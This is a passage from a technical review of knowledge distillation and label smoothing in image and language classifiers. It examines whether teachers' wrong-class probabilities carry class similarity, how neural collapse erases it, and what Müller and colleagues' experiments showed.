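| ShuffleNet-V1 from ResNet32×4 | 70.50 | 74.29 | 70.52 | 74.91 |
| WRN-16-2 from WRN-40-2 | 73.26 | 74.96 | 70.96 | 74.76 |
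| ShuffleNet-V1 from WRN-40-2 | 70.50 | 74.92 | 70.62 | 75.12 |

The correct-class part had no effect on two students and harmed the other two, while the wrong-class part matched or beat full distillation in three cases out of four. Zhao and colleagues called the knowledge among the wrong classes the main reason distillation works. They found that the correct-class part helps when the training data is harder. For example, adding it to the wrong-class part raised ResNet8×4's accuracy by 1.51 points when the images were strongly distorted.

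KD-pt and the correct-class part both discard similarity, but they treat the wrong classes differently. KD-pt sets an equal target for each wrong class, which pushes their probabilities together. The correct-class part sets no targets for individual wrong classes, so it doesn't smooth them. The wrong-class part could therefore succeed because of the teacher's pattern or because those classes have some soft target. None of the versions in the table gives those classes equal targets, which would test this.

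When Zhao and colleagues used the wrong-class part on its own, they also dropped the factor 1 − t_c, which reduces its weight in full distillation. For an image with t_c = 0.99, dropping the factor multiplies the weight of the wrong-class part by 100. Their results are good evidence that ordinary distillation underuses the wrong classes, but weaker evidence that similarity explains why ordinary distillation helps.

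### Distillation as learned label smoothing

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, argued that distillation is largely a form of regularisation. Distillation and label smoothing both add a softer second target to the hard label, and at high temperature the teacher's output comes close to label smoothing's uniform distribution. They concluded that this softening is at least as important as similarity between classes.

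Their first experiments used teachers that were poorly trained or smaller than the student. A ResNet18 trained for only one pass through the CIFAR-100 training set classified 15.48% of test images correctly. As a teacher, it still raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network, from 68.38% to 70.65%. A fully trained ResNet18 raised it to 71.05%. When the roles were reversed, MobileNetV2 raised ResNet18's accuracy by 1.41 points.

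Neither result rules out class similarity as the reason a student improves. An accuracy of 15% is far above the 1% expected from guessing, and a network may learn to separate trees from fish well before it can separate oaks from maples. MobileNetV2 was less accurate than its larger student, but its outputs presumably still reflected well which classes resemble each other.

A more decisive test used a hand-made teacher that carries no information about class similarity. For every image, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other classes. A temperature of 20 or more then softens these probabilities. To match this teacher on CIFAR-100, a student's correct logit must exceed each of the other 99 by the same amount, about 9.2. MobileNetV2 gained 2.50 points from the hand-made teacher and 2.67 from a trained one. ShuffleNetV2, another small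 network, gained 1.75 and 1.71. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the trained teachers did slightly better for all four students. Ordinary label smoothing helped less than the hand-made teacher on both datasets, adding only 0.94 points for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100, so how the targets are softened matters even when they contain no similarity information.

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) notes that several papers have concluded from such results that class similarity can't be the only reason a student improves, since it can improve even when its targets give all wrong classes the same probability.

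Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, replied that the two methods usually push a student's confidence in opposite directions. Confidence was measured by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. The student was DistilBERT, a compact language model, and the teacher was the larger BERT. Compared with hard labels, label smoothing raised the student's entropy and distillation from BERT lowered it on all four tasks. On the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, for example, average entropy was 0.11 with hard labels, 0.69 with label smoothing and 0.05 with distillation.

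This is because the second target in label smoothing, a uniform distribution, always pulls the student towards higher entropy, whereas a teacher can raise or lower it. When Sultan reversed the roles, using DistilBERT to teach BERT, entropy rose on three of the four tasks, but by much less than with label smoothing.

This is a good objection to equating the methods, but it doesn't show that similarity helps. Three of Sultan's four tasks have only two classes, so there is no pattern among wrong classes for the teacher to pass on. Distillation still raised accuracy on those tasks by 0.7 to 1.0 points over hard labels. Sultan used one random seed, so the exact gains are uncertain, but if they are real they must come from the teacher's confidence in each answer.

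### Small datasets and large teachers

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the answer depends on how much data the student has. The researchers trained teachers on a full dataset and students on only part of it. The table gives the students' CIFAR-100 accuracy with hard labels and the change, in percentage points, when each alternative replaces them.

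| Share of the teacher's data | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44% | +0.48 | +9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36% | +0.38 | +25.46 |
| 40% | 65.66% | +0.60 | +8.75 |
| 100% | 74.42% | +0.47 | +2.12 |

Lanzillotta and colleagues rejected the label-smoothing account of distillation because label smoothing gave a gain of about half a point at every dataset size, while the gain from distillation was twelve times as large with a tenth of the data as with all of it. They also found that turning the teacher's outputs into hard labels reduced the gains from distillation, especially for small datasets.

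They regard their results as further support for dark knowledge, partly because distilled image students developed features more like the teacher's. In language models, however, distilled students' features were often less like the teacher's than those of students trained without distillation. The comparison also lacks a teacher with scrambled or equal wrong-class probabilities, which would directly test whether similarity helps. Still, softness and confidence alone seem unlikely to explain a gain of 25 points. With a tenth of the data, the student has only 50 images per class. Wrong-class probabilities from a teacher trained on 500 per class can make each image informative about several classes, as they did for the missing 3s.

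A larger, more accurate teacher sometimes produces a worse student. In *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2024) traced this to the probabilities that teachers give to the wrong classes. They found that large and small teachers rank these classes in broadly the same way, but that large ones give them more nearly equal probabilities. Students learned better from large teachers after Li and colleagues widened the differences between those probabilities, which suggests that students use them. Tang and colleagues had attributed the same problem to the teacher's confidence. In their explanation, a large teacher may be almost equally sure of every image, so its outputs no longer distinguish easy images from hard ones. Both effects could occur in the same teacher.

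Kang and Kim tried to supply class-level similarity without a teacher. During training, they recorded how often a network mistook each class for each other class, then used these frequencies as soft targets. With the same length of training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 0.99 points for a ResNet-18 and 0.15 for a ResNet-50, but fell by 0.32 for a DenseNet-121. They did not compare this method with label smoothing, so even the ResNet-18's gain may come from softening the targets rather than from class similarity. They also found that students of an ordinary teacher used about 60 features per image, compared with 71 for the same network trained alone, and interpreted distillation as regularising the features a network learns.

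### How much of the gain depends on similarity

The experiments that remove or scramble class similarity let us roughly estimate how much of a student's gain from distillation doesn't require it. We divide the student's gain in those experiments by its gain from full distillation.

| Student and dataset | Control | Full gain (points) | Gain without similarity (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
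| Four DenseNets, CIFAR-100 (average) | DKPP | 0.99 | 0.38 | 38% |
| Eight-layer network, CIFAR-10 | DKPP | 1.62 | 0.87 | 54% |
| Six-layer network, CIFAR-10 | DKPP | 1.37 | 1.12 | 82% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | KD-pt | 3.43 | 2.57 | 75% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | KD-pt | 1.15 | 0.66 | 57% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | Hand-made teacher | 2.67 | 2.50 | 94% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | Hand-made teacher | 0.68 | 0.45 | 66% |

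The shares are imprecise because many of the gains are barely larger than the variation between runs. The ingredients also overlap. On CIFAR-100, KD-pt alone achieved 75% of the full gain and KD-sim alone achieved 52%, a total of more than 100%. None of these controls uses a teacher whose training removed the similarity between classes, as label smoothing does.

When a student has the full training set, class similarity probably accounts for less than half of the improvement in most cases, and sometimes for almost none. The DenseNets are the main exception. Similarity probably matters much more when the student has few images of a class. When the student has no images of a class, as with the missing 3s, neither softness nor confidence can replace similarity.

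## Why label smoothing makes the wrong classes equally distant

The loss function is enough to explain why label smoothing weakens the similarity between classes in a network's outputs. For a wrong class k, the slope with respect to the logit (the probability minus the target) is

p_k with hard labels

p_k − α/K with label smoothing

With hard labels, every training step lowers the logit of a wrong class. With smoothing, a step lowers that logit only if the class's probability is above α/K, and raises it if the probability is below α/K.

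Suppose a four-class network gives a picture of a dog the probabilities 0.9 for dog, 0.08 for cat, 0.015 for cow and 0.005 for car. With α = 0.1, the smoothed target is 0.925 for dog and 0.025 for each of the others.

| Class | Probability | Slope, hard label | Slope, smoothed label | Direction of the logit with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.025 | up |
| cat | 0.08 | +0.08 | +0.055 | down |
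| cow | 0.015 | +0.015 | −0.010 | up |
| car | 0.005 | +0.005 | −0.020 | up |

The hard label lowers all three wrong logits. Smoothing lowers only cat, the class most like a dog, and raises car faster than cow.

This step brings the logits for cat and car together equally fast under both losses. The slope for cat exceeds the slope for car by 0.075 in both columns, because α/K cancels. The difference between the two probabilities draws the logits together. With hard labels, this difference shrinks as the probabilities of the wrong classes fall towards zero, so the convergence slows. With smoothing, those probabilities settle around 0.025, and the logits keep converging until they are equal.

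To calculate the size of this effect, we can let the four logits of the dog picture move freely and subtract the slope from each logit at each step. The ratio of cat's probability to car's then changes as follows.

| Steps | Hard label | Smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 200 | about 4 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 1.00 |

After 10,000 steps with the hard label, the network gives dog a probability of 0.9999, but cat is still almost twice as probable as car. Once two wrong logits are close, halving the gap between them takes 2^K times as many steps as training has already run, where K is the number of classes. That is 16 times for four classes and about 1,000 times for ten. With smoothing, each step closes a fixed fraction of the gap, about α/K. In a real network, all pictures share the same weights, so the logits can't move this freely, and the calculation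 is only a guide to relative speed.

### The gap at the optimum

Smoothed training has nothing left to change once every slope is zero. The probability of the correct class is then 1 − α + α/K and that of each wrong class is α/K. Dividing one by the other and taking the logarithm gives the optimal gap between the correct logit and any wrong one:

z_correct − z_wrong = ln(K(1 − α)/α + 1)

At α = 0.1, the optimal gap between the correct class's logit and each wrong class's logit is 3.6 for four classes, 4.5 for ten, 6.8 for 100 and 9.1 for 1,000. The gap shrinks as α grows and disappears at α = 1. With hard labels, no finite gap is optimal.

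The gaps that *Bag of Tricks* measured on ImageNet fit this formula, but they are gaps to the average of the other logits, so they don't show whether the wrong logits were equal.

*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) rewrites the two losses in a form that makes the reason for the tie easier to see. Let M_k be the margin of the correct class over wrong class k, that is, the correct logit minus z_k. The losses are then

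hard label: log(1 + Σ exp(−M_k))

smoothed label: log(1 + Σ exp(−M_k)) + (α/K) Σ M_k

where the sums run over the wrong classes. Widening a margin always reduces the logarithm, at a rate of p_k per unit. Smoothing adds a cost of α/K per unit, so widening the margin pays only while p_k is above α/K. Since the cost is the same for every wrong class, all the margins stop at the same value.

*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Ross et al., 2024) reached the same conclusion by holding the probability of the correct class fixed. The hard-label loss then doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes, whereas the smoothed loss is lowest when the split is equal. For the dog picture, the smoothed loss is 0.398 with the probabilities in the table, but would be 0.353 if cat, cow and car each had a third of the remaining 0.1. The hard-label loss is 0.105 in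 both cases.

At the exact optimum, every dog picture produces the same output, (0.925, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). The average output for dogs gives all wrong classes the same probability, which removes class-level similarity. Image-level similarity is also lost because no picture's output differs from that average. Raising the temperature can't recover either kind of similarity. The network still classifies every training picture correctly.

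Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, described this loss of information more generally. An information bottleneck is a representation that keeps as much information as possible about the label while limiting what it keeps about the input. Kudo proved that label smoothing can produce optimal representations of this kind if the network is flexible enough and no input appears with two different labels.

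Similarity between classes can survive label smoothing when labels conflict. Suppose a dataset contains the same picture twice, once labeled dog and once labeled cat. The two smoothed targets average to (0.475, 0.475, 0.025, 0.025), so the best output for that picture preserves the resemblance between dog and cat. Kudo's experiments confirmed that label smoothing is not always an optimal bottleneck when labels conflict. Standard image datasets rarely contain such conflicts, so their labels do little to make the network assign different probabilities to the wrong classes.

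### From logits to distances

Müller and colleagues interpreted the tie geometrically, with the formula for squared distance that Tang and colleagues later applied to distillation. For two wrong classes i and j, the squared distances from an image's features x to the two templates differ by

‖x − w_i‖² − ‖x − w_j‖² = ‖w_i‖² − ‖w_j‖² − 2(z_i − z_j)

If all templates have the same length, the first two terms on the right cancel, and classes with equal logits have templates equally far from x. The features of the dog picture then lie closest to the dog template and equally far from the templates for cat, cow and car. The squared distance to a wrong template exceeds the squared distance to the correct one by twice the logit gap. At the optimum for α = 0.1, this difference is about 9 for ten classes and 18 for 1,000.

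This depends on the templates being equally long, which Müller and colleagues say they usually are. If two templates had equal logits but squared lengths of 4 and 5, their squared distances from x would differ by 1. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats distance as only an approximate measure of the logit. A student learns from outputs that depend only on the logits, so unequal lengths would make the distances unequal but wouldn't restore any dark knowledge.

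Equal logits also don't require identical features. The outputs depend only on the differences between K logits, so they constrain the features in at most K − 1 directions. In a network with ten classes and 512 features, that leaves at least 503 directions in which two dog pictures could differ without affecting their outputs. The loss erases similarity from the outputs, but it acts on the features only in the directions that affect those outputs.

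### How many dimensions equal distances need

The wrong classes can get equal probabilities for pictures of every class only if the features have enough dimensions. The most efficient arrangement places the K templates at equal distances from one another and the features of each class in the direction of its own template. Two equidistant points fit on a line, three form an equilateral triangle in a plane, and four form a regular tetrahedron in three-dimensional space. In general, K equidistant points form a regular simplex, which needs K − 1 dimensions.

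To see why, put one of the points at the origin and call the common distance s. The other K − 1 points are vectors of length s that also lie s apart, so the dot product of any two of them is s²/2. If a weighted sum of these vectors is zero, taking its dot product with each vector shows that every weight must be zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, so they need K − 1 dimensions.

The same limit applies to less efficient arrangements. If each class has the same logit gap over all the others, the table of average logits contains K − 1 independent patterns. Features with d dimensions can produce at most d such patterns, so d must be at least K − 1.

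Image classifiers can usually place all the classes at equal distances from each other, since the penultimate layer tends to have more features than there are classes. Müller and colleagues point out that translation is different. Their English-to-German model chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, from about 30,000 possibilities, but it has only 512 features. A simplex with 30,000 equally spaced points needs 29,999 dimensions, so the wrong tokens can't all be equally distant.

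The templates of 30,000 tokens can't form a regular simplex in 512 dimensions, but they can come fairly close. In a simplex with 30,000 corners, the cosine between any two directions from the centre is practically zero. For 30,000 directions in 512 dimensions, the root mean square of the cosines is at least 0.044. The optimal logit gap at α = 0.1 would be 12.5, so if each token's features point along its template, the wrong logits must vary by at least about 12.5 × 0.044 = 0.55 around their average. A wrong token whose logit is higher by that amount is about 1.7 times as probable as an average one. The smoothed target is the same for all wrong tokens, so it doesn't determine which ones end up more probable, and words of similar meaning can stay close together.

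Translation also departs from the simple theory because some tokens are far more common than others, and the model predicts only about 80% of the next tokens correctly even on its training data. Many sentences can also continue in more than one way, and Kudo's proof excludes this kind of conflict between labels. Müller and colleagues therefore left open whether smoothing would make a translation model a worse teacher.

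### What hard labels do in the limit

A hard label sets no target for the gap between logits, so it is less obvious where the wrong classes end up. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this by continuing to train networks that already classified every training picture correctly. They tested three network designs on seven datasets and found that the features approached a very regular arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

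- The features of all training images in a class converge on the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart, so that they form a simplex.
- Each class template points in the direction of its class mean.
- The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the image's features.

In this simplex, the cosine between any two class means is −1/(K − 1), the most negative value that K directions can all share.

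With three classes, dog, cat and car, the class means could lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle. Every pair is 1.73 apart, with a cosine of −0.5. If each class's template points the same way as its mean and has length s, the logits of a dog picture are s for dog and −0.5s for both cat and car, even though dogs look more like cats than like cars.

The logit gap is 1.5s. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 sets it to ln 28, or about 3.3, so s is about 2.2. With hard labels and no other constraint, s would grow without limit, and the triangle would get larger but keep its shape.

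In the theory, hard labels lead to a tie mainly because of weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of the weights. For a given probability of the correct class, the hard-label loss doesn't depend on how the wrong classes share the rest. But weight decay penalizes large margins, and for a given total margin, the loss is lowest when all the margins are equal. In the earlier dog picture, the margins over cat, cow and car are 2.4, 4.1 and 5.2. Replacing all three with their average, 3.9, would reduce the hard-label loss from 0.105 to 0.059. Car is already so improbable that most of the margin over it does little to reduce the loss, while a wider margin over cat would remove most of the loss that remains.

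### The same end point at different speeds

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) proved in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that hard and smoothed labels lead to the same arrangement. Their proof also covers focal loss, which gives less weight to pictures the network already classifies well. Earlier work had covered squared error. Under their assumptions, each loss reaches its lowest value only at neural collapse. For label smoothing, they also proved that training can't get stuck at a local minimum elsewhere. They concluded that any advantage of one loss over another arises because training stops before it reaches neural collapse.

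Guo and colleagues worked out the solution exactly. In it, the probability of each wrong class is

(α + ω)/K, where ω = λ√(KN)

Here N is the number of training images, and λ is the strength of the weight decay, more precisely the geometric mean of its strengths for templates and for features. The logit gap is

ln(K/(α + ω) − K + 1)

Without weight decay, this is the gap derived above. In the formula, α and ω are added together, so weight decay has the same effect on the final outputs as label smoothing. Hard labels with ω = 0.1 give the same probabilities as smoothing with α = 0.1 and negligible weight decay. If α + ω reaches 1, all the logits become zero and the network can no longer distinguish the classes.

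For ten classes and ω = 0.01, the gap is 6.9 with hard labels and 4.4 with α = 0.1. The two solutions differ only in scale, and in both the wrong classes tie exactly.

To explain why training converges faster with smoothing, Guo and colleagues compared the curvature of the two losses near the solution. They calculated the condition number, which is the ratio of the strongest curvature to the weakest nonzero curvature. A lower ratio usually allows faster training. The ratio equals K times the probability of the correct class, so it is always lower with smoothing. But in the ten-class example it falls only from 9.9 to 9.0, which seems too little to explain a marked increase in speed.

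Their formulas suggest a better explanation. Curvature is weakest in the directions that separate one wrong class from another, where it is proportional to the wrong-class probability times the logit gap. In the example, smoothing multiplies this curvature by about seven, so at the same learning rate, the remaining differences between wrong classes should disappear about seven times as fast. This agrees with the calculation for the single dog picture, in which the hard label became ineffective as the secondary probabilities shrank.

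Guo and colleagues trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another image dataset, for 800 passes through the training data, both without smoothing (α = 0) and with it (α = 0.05). They measured how widely the features spread within each class, relative to the distances between classes, and how far the average logits were from a perfect simplex. With smoothing, both measures fell faster and ended lower. When a smoothed and an unsmoothed network had the same spread within classes, the smoothed one was closer to a simplex. Smoothing therefore equalises the distances between classes earlier relative to the shrinking of each class, rather than only speeding up the same process. The advantage held for α from roughly 0.02 to 0.8, but very small or very large values led to less collapse.

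Zhou and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with four losses, for up to 800 passes through the training data. The networks approached neural collapse with all four losses. Test accuracy was nearly the same across losses for the widest networks after the longest training, but it differed noticeably for some narrower networks and shorter runs.

Together, the two studies suggest that hard-label and smoothed training lead to the same end point in theory, but that smoothed networks approach it faster in practice. After 800 passes, the hard-label networks that Guo and colleagues trained had still not caught up with the smoothed ones. If the theory describes real networks well, a hard-label teacher has dark knowledge partly because its training is unfinished, and much longer training should weaken that knowledge, as label smoothing does.

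### What the theory leaves out

The assumptions behind these proofs exclude similarity between classes, so we can't use the proofs to learn how strongly that similarity resists collapse. Zhou and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both use an unconstrained feature model, which treats the features of each training image as free variables. The optimiser can therefore give an image any features, regardless of its pixels.

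In such a model, cat and car are interchangeable because both classes have the same number of images and nothing records what those images look like. Swapping the two names leaves the problem unchanged, so if one solution placed cat closer to dog than car is, an equally good solution would place car closer. Since the proofs show that the best arrangement is unique apart from rotation, all classes must be equally far apart.

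This argument only works if the classes are balanced. If there were more cats than cars, the two classes would no longer be interchangeable, and their distances from dog could differ. But that difference would reflect how common each class is, not how it looks. The proofs also assume at least as many features as classes, so they don't cover the translation model, which has fewer.

A real network has to compute its features from pixels. Images that look alike tend to produce similar features, and separating them takes more training or larger weights than separating images that look nothing alike. The features of dogs and cats should therefore move apart more slowly than those of dogs and cars, and some fine structure can survive even in networks that look almost fully collapsed.

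In *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) criticised the unconstrained features model as "data-agnostic" and analysed a three-layer network with actual inputs. They proved that the features of each class lie close to their mean whenever the training loss and its slope are both small, and that training with squared error reaches such a state. This supports the claim that image-level similarity is lost on the training set, without assuming that the features can vary freely. However, their proof doesn't cover the distances between classes, so it leaves open whether class-level similarity also disappears.

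*The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (2026) also uses free features, but finds that the class means can be at right angles to one another instead of forming a simplex. As the penalty on the biases increases, the means move gradually from right angles to a simplex. Class means of equal length at right angles are also equally far apart, so this arrangement wouldn't restore any similarity between classes.

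*CÆNL* (2026) reviews a theoretical result that could matter more. When the model has several layers after the free features, a lower-dimensional arrangement can be better than full collapse. In a layer where the class means occupy fewer than K − 1 dimensions, they can't all be equidistant. But this model contains no pixels either, so nothing in it would make cat and dog the pair that stays close.

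Researchers also disagree about how far real networks collapse. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) argues that the features of trained networks don't support the hypothesis that each class shrinks to a single point. The disagreement may partly be about degree, since Papyan and colleagues describe a trend that appears late in training, and training often stops before then.

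The result also depends on which images researchers examine. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) confirmed neural collapse on training images in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, but found that it does not hold on test images. A network could therefore give nearly identical outputs for all the dogs it trained on but varied outputs for new dogs. Distillation usually reuses the teacher's training images, where collapse is strongest. Kang and Kim used test images when they compared a teacher's averages with another network's mistakes, so they could find similarity between classes even if it had largely disappeared from the targets that a student learns from.

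## The 2019 evidence that smoothing erases similarity

The theory describes where training would end if it ran long enough, but ordinary training stops earlier. The main evidence that ordinary smoothed networks lose dark knowledge comes from Müller and colleagues, who came across the effect while repeating Hinton's MNIST distillation experiment. When they replaced one of the teacher's regularisers with label smoothing, the teacher made fewer errors than the original teacher, but its student made more errors than the original student.

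To find out why, they plotted the features of networks trained with and without smoothing and estimated how much the logits reveal about individual pictures. They also trained students from teachers with different amounts of smoothing. (A separate part of the paper found that smoothing brings a network's confidence closer to its accuracy.)

### Features in the plane of three templates

A network has too many features to plot directly, so Müller and colleagues picked three classes and found the plane that passes through their templates in feature space. They then projected the features of pictures from those classes onto this plane. For the two CIFAR datasets, they used 100 pictures of each class.

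A picture's position in this plane depends on only two numbers:

x · (w₁ − w₂) = z₁ − z₂

x · (w₁ − w₃) = z₁ − z₃

The plot therefore shows the logit differences among the three classes, which determine their relative probabilities. If smoothing worked perfectly, all pictures of a class would land on one point, and the three points would form an equilateral triangle.

Müller and colleagues made such plots for three networks, each trained once with hard labels and once with α = 0.1. The table gives each version's accuracy in per cent.

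| Dataset and network | Classes in the plots | Hard labels | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | airplane, automobile, bird | 86.8 ± 0.2 | 86.7 ± 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | beaver, dolphin, otter | 72.1 ± 0.3 | 72.7 ± 0.3 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | tench, meerkat, cleaver; toy poodle, miniature poodle, tench | 80.9 | 80.9 |

With hard labels, the training pictures of each class formed a distinct but broad cluster. Smoothing made the clusters much tighter and placed them at the corners of a regular triangle, as the derivation of equal distances predicts. On CIFAR-100, it also brought the clusters much closer together, because smoothing limits the logit gap. Two networks can evidently arrange their classes differently and still be equally accurate, since smoothing barely changed accuracy. The difference on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between runs, and there was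 none on ImageNet.

The CIFAR-100 plot is the most relevant of these to class similarity. Beaver, dolphin and otter all belong to the aquatic mammals superclass, but a beaver looks more like an otter than like a dolphin. In a regular triangle, all three classes are equally far apart, so that difference in similarity is lost.

The plots would show three separate clusters for any accurate network, because a network uses templates to tell classes apart and each plane passes through three of them. Only the width of the clusters and the regularity of the triangle count as evidence, and Müller and colleagues judged both by eye. Each plot also leaves out every other class, so two poodles at the same point could have quite different logits for the other 997 ImageNet classes. The paper shows one of 120 possible planes for CIFAR-10, one of 161,700 for CIFAR-100 and two of about 166 million for ImageNet.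 Later measurements of neural collapse, which cover all classes at once, make it unlikely that these planes were exceptional.

### Two poodles and a fish

The last plot shows two classes that look almost the same, toy poodle and miniature poodle, and an unrelated class, tench (a freshwater fish). The network had trouble separating the two poodle breeds even on its training pictures, with or without smoothing.

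With hard labels, the poodle clusters lay close together, each spread about evenly in all directions, and there was a continuous range of pictures between the poodles and the tench. Müller and colleagues suggested that one could use this range to measure "how much a poodle is a particular tench". With smoothing, the poodles formed an arc, and the range between them and the tench virtually disappeared.

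The smoothed targets explain the arc. For every poodle picture, the target is 0.0001 for tench and about 0.9 for the two poodle breeds combined. When the network can identify a picture as a toy poodle, the toy logit should exceed the tench logit by 9.1. When it cannot distinguish the breeds, it should give each a probability of about 0.45, so both logits exceed the tench logit by 8.4. If the three templates are equally far apart, the ambiguous picture lies about 11% farther from the tench cluster than the identified one. A straight line between the two poodle corners would pass 13% closer to the tench cluster than the corners are. The poodles therefore follow a curve at a roughly constant distance from the tench cluster.

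Smoothing erased only some of the similarity information in this plot. Pictures along the arc still range from clearly toy poodle to clearly miniature poodle, with ambiguous cases in between, but the network lost the variation in how close each poodle was to the tench.

The meaning of that variation is less clear. A poodle near the tench cluster might share something with pictures of tench, such as a background, or the network might simply recognise it less easily. Halving all of a picture's features would halve its logit differences (apart from the biases), moving it towards the tench and every other wrong class. A plane with only one unrelated class can't separate these explanations. When they presented the paper, Müller and colleagues listed both differences in confidence within a class and similarity between classes as lost information.

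### Training pictures and new pictures

The clusters were tight on training pictures but looser on validation pictures, which the network had not trained on. One CIFAR-100 class that formed a very tight cluster in training spread towards the centre of the triangle in validation, covering the full range from certain to uncertain predictions. Müller and colleagues focused on the training pictures because a student normally learns from those.

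Networks trained with label smoothing still seem to respond to class similarity in new pictures, judging by a count of their mistakes. A reviewer had asked whether smoothing would help a network tell similar classes apart. In reply, *Authors' response for paper "When Does Label Smoothing Help?"* divided the errors of CIFAR-100 networks into those within a superclass and those across superclasses, averaging over five runs.

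| Training | All errors | Within the superclass | Across superclasses | Share within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2,786 | 1,209 | 1,577 | 43.4% |
| Label smoothing | 2,732 | 1,217 | 1,515 | 44.6% |

Smoothing slightly reduced the errors across superclasses and left those within a superclass almost unchanged. Müller and colleagues found this unintuitive and wanted more experiments before drawing conclusions. Only four of the 99 wrong alternatives for each class share its superclass, so random mistakes would stay within the superclass about 4% of the time. The smoothed network's mistakes did so eleven times as often, slightly more than the hard-label network's. The smoothed network therefore still tended to confuse a new picture's class with a similar one, despite whatever smoothing erased from its outputs on training pictures.

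### How many pictures a logit difference can tell apart

The plots don't quantify the loss, so Müller and colleagues also estimated mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Here, it measures how much a single number that the network computes from a picture narrows down which of 600 training pictures it was.

An exact calculation would be useless here because a network without randomness can encode its input in arbitrarily fine differences, as Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. If 600 pictures produce 600 different numbers, each number identifies its picture, even if the numbers differ only in the tenth decimal place. The measure becomes informative only when some noise blurs such differences.

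Müller and colleagues took their noise from data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of pictures during training. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They took 300 airplanes and 300 dogs from the CIFAR-10 training set. X is the index of the picture, from 1 to 600.
2. They computed the difference between the airplane logit and the dog logit for randomly augmented versions of each picture. This difference is Y.
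3. They averaged Y over five versions of each picture x to get its mean μ_x, and assumed that the values scatter around this mean in a Gaussian bell curve. The variance σ² is the same for all pictures.
4. They compared how well each value fits its own picture with how well it fits the 600 pictures on average.

With y_x as the value for an augmented version of picture x, the estimate is

Î = average over x of log [ g(y_x − μ_x) / average over x′ of g(y_x − μ_x′) ], where g(d) = exp(−d²/2σ²)

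If augmentation hardly moves the values and all 600 means are far apart, the numerator is 600 times the denominator, so the estimate reaches its maximum of log 600, or 6.4. If all the pictures have the same mean, the ratio is 1 and the estimate is zero. If they fall into two equal groups, each with its own mean, the estimate is log 2, or 0.69. Goldfeld and colleagues give the general rule that the information is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that can still be told apart despite the noise.

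The estimate was very small just after initialisation. It rose rapidly at the start of training, then fell slowly, especially in the network with label smoothing. Late in training it stayed slightly above log 2. By then the logit difference contained enough information to tell whether a picture showed an airplane or a dog, but almost no information about which airplane or dog it was.

The small excess over log 2 may be an artifact of averaging over only five versions of each picture, which makes the means imprecise. If the value being tested is also one of the five used to compute its picture's mean, it will fit that mean slightly too well. The estimate would then be about 0.11 above log 2 even if all dogs were indistinguishable. The smaller logits of smoothed networks do not distort the result, because halving every logit would also halve the noise and leave the estimate unchanged.

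One pair of classes is weak evidence for a general claim. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs, and airplane and dog are among the most dissimilar. A similar pair such as cat and dog might well retain more information, as the two poodle classes did along their arc.

The estimate also doesn't test similarity between classes. Suppose every dog picture produced exactly the same output, with 0.08 for cat and 0.005 for car. The logit difference between airplane and dog would then be the same for all dogs, and the estimate could be log 2, even though the output still ranked cat far above car. The experiment measured the loss of variation between images in one logit difference. That difference is also one of the two numbers that determine a picture's position in any plane through the airplane and dog templates, so the estimate isn't independent of the plots. It measures how tight the clusters are, but the evidence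 that the classes are equally far apart comes from the plots and the theory.

In *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) used a broader measure that covers all the classes at once and needs neither augmentation nor a Gaussian assumption. For each image, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output and the average output for that image's class, then averaged over all images. This also measures only image-level variation, since it is zero whenever all images of a class produce the same output.

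### Students of smoothed teachers

The MNIST result that started the investigation is simple to state. The teacher in the original experiment used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Replacing dropout with label smoothing at α = 0.1 had these effects on the test error:

| Teacher's training | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels with dropout | 0.67% | 0.74% |
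| Label smoothing without dropout | 0.59% | 0.91% |

On 10,000 test digits, the teacher trained with label smoothing made eight fewer errors than the one trained without it, but its student made 17 more than the other teacher's student. Hinton's student had made 146 errors without a teacher, so even a smoothed teacher probably helped a lot. The two teachers also differed in dropout, which only the unsmoothed one used, and 17 digits is a small difference for an experiment with no reported repeats.

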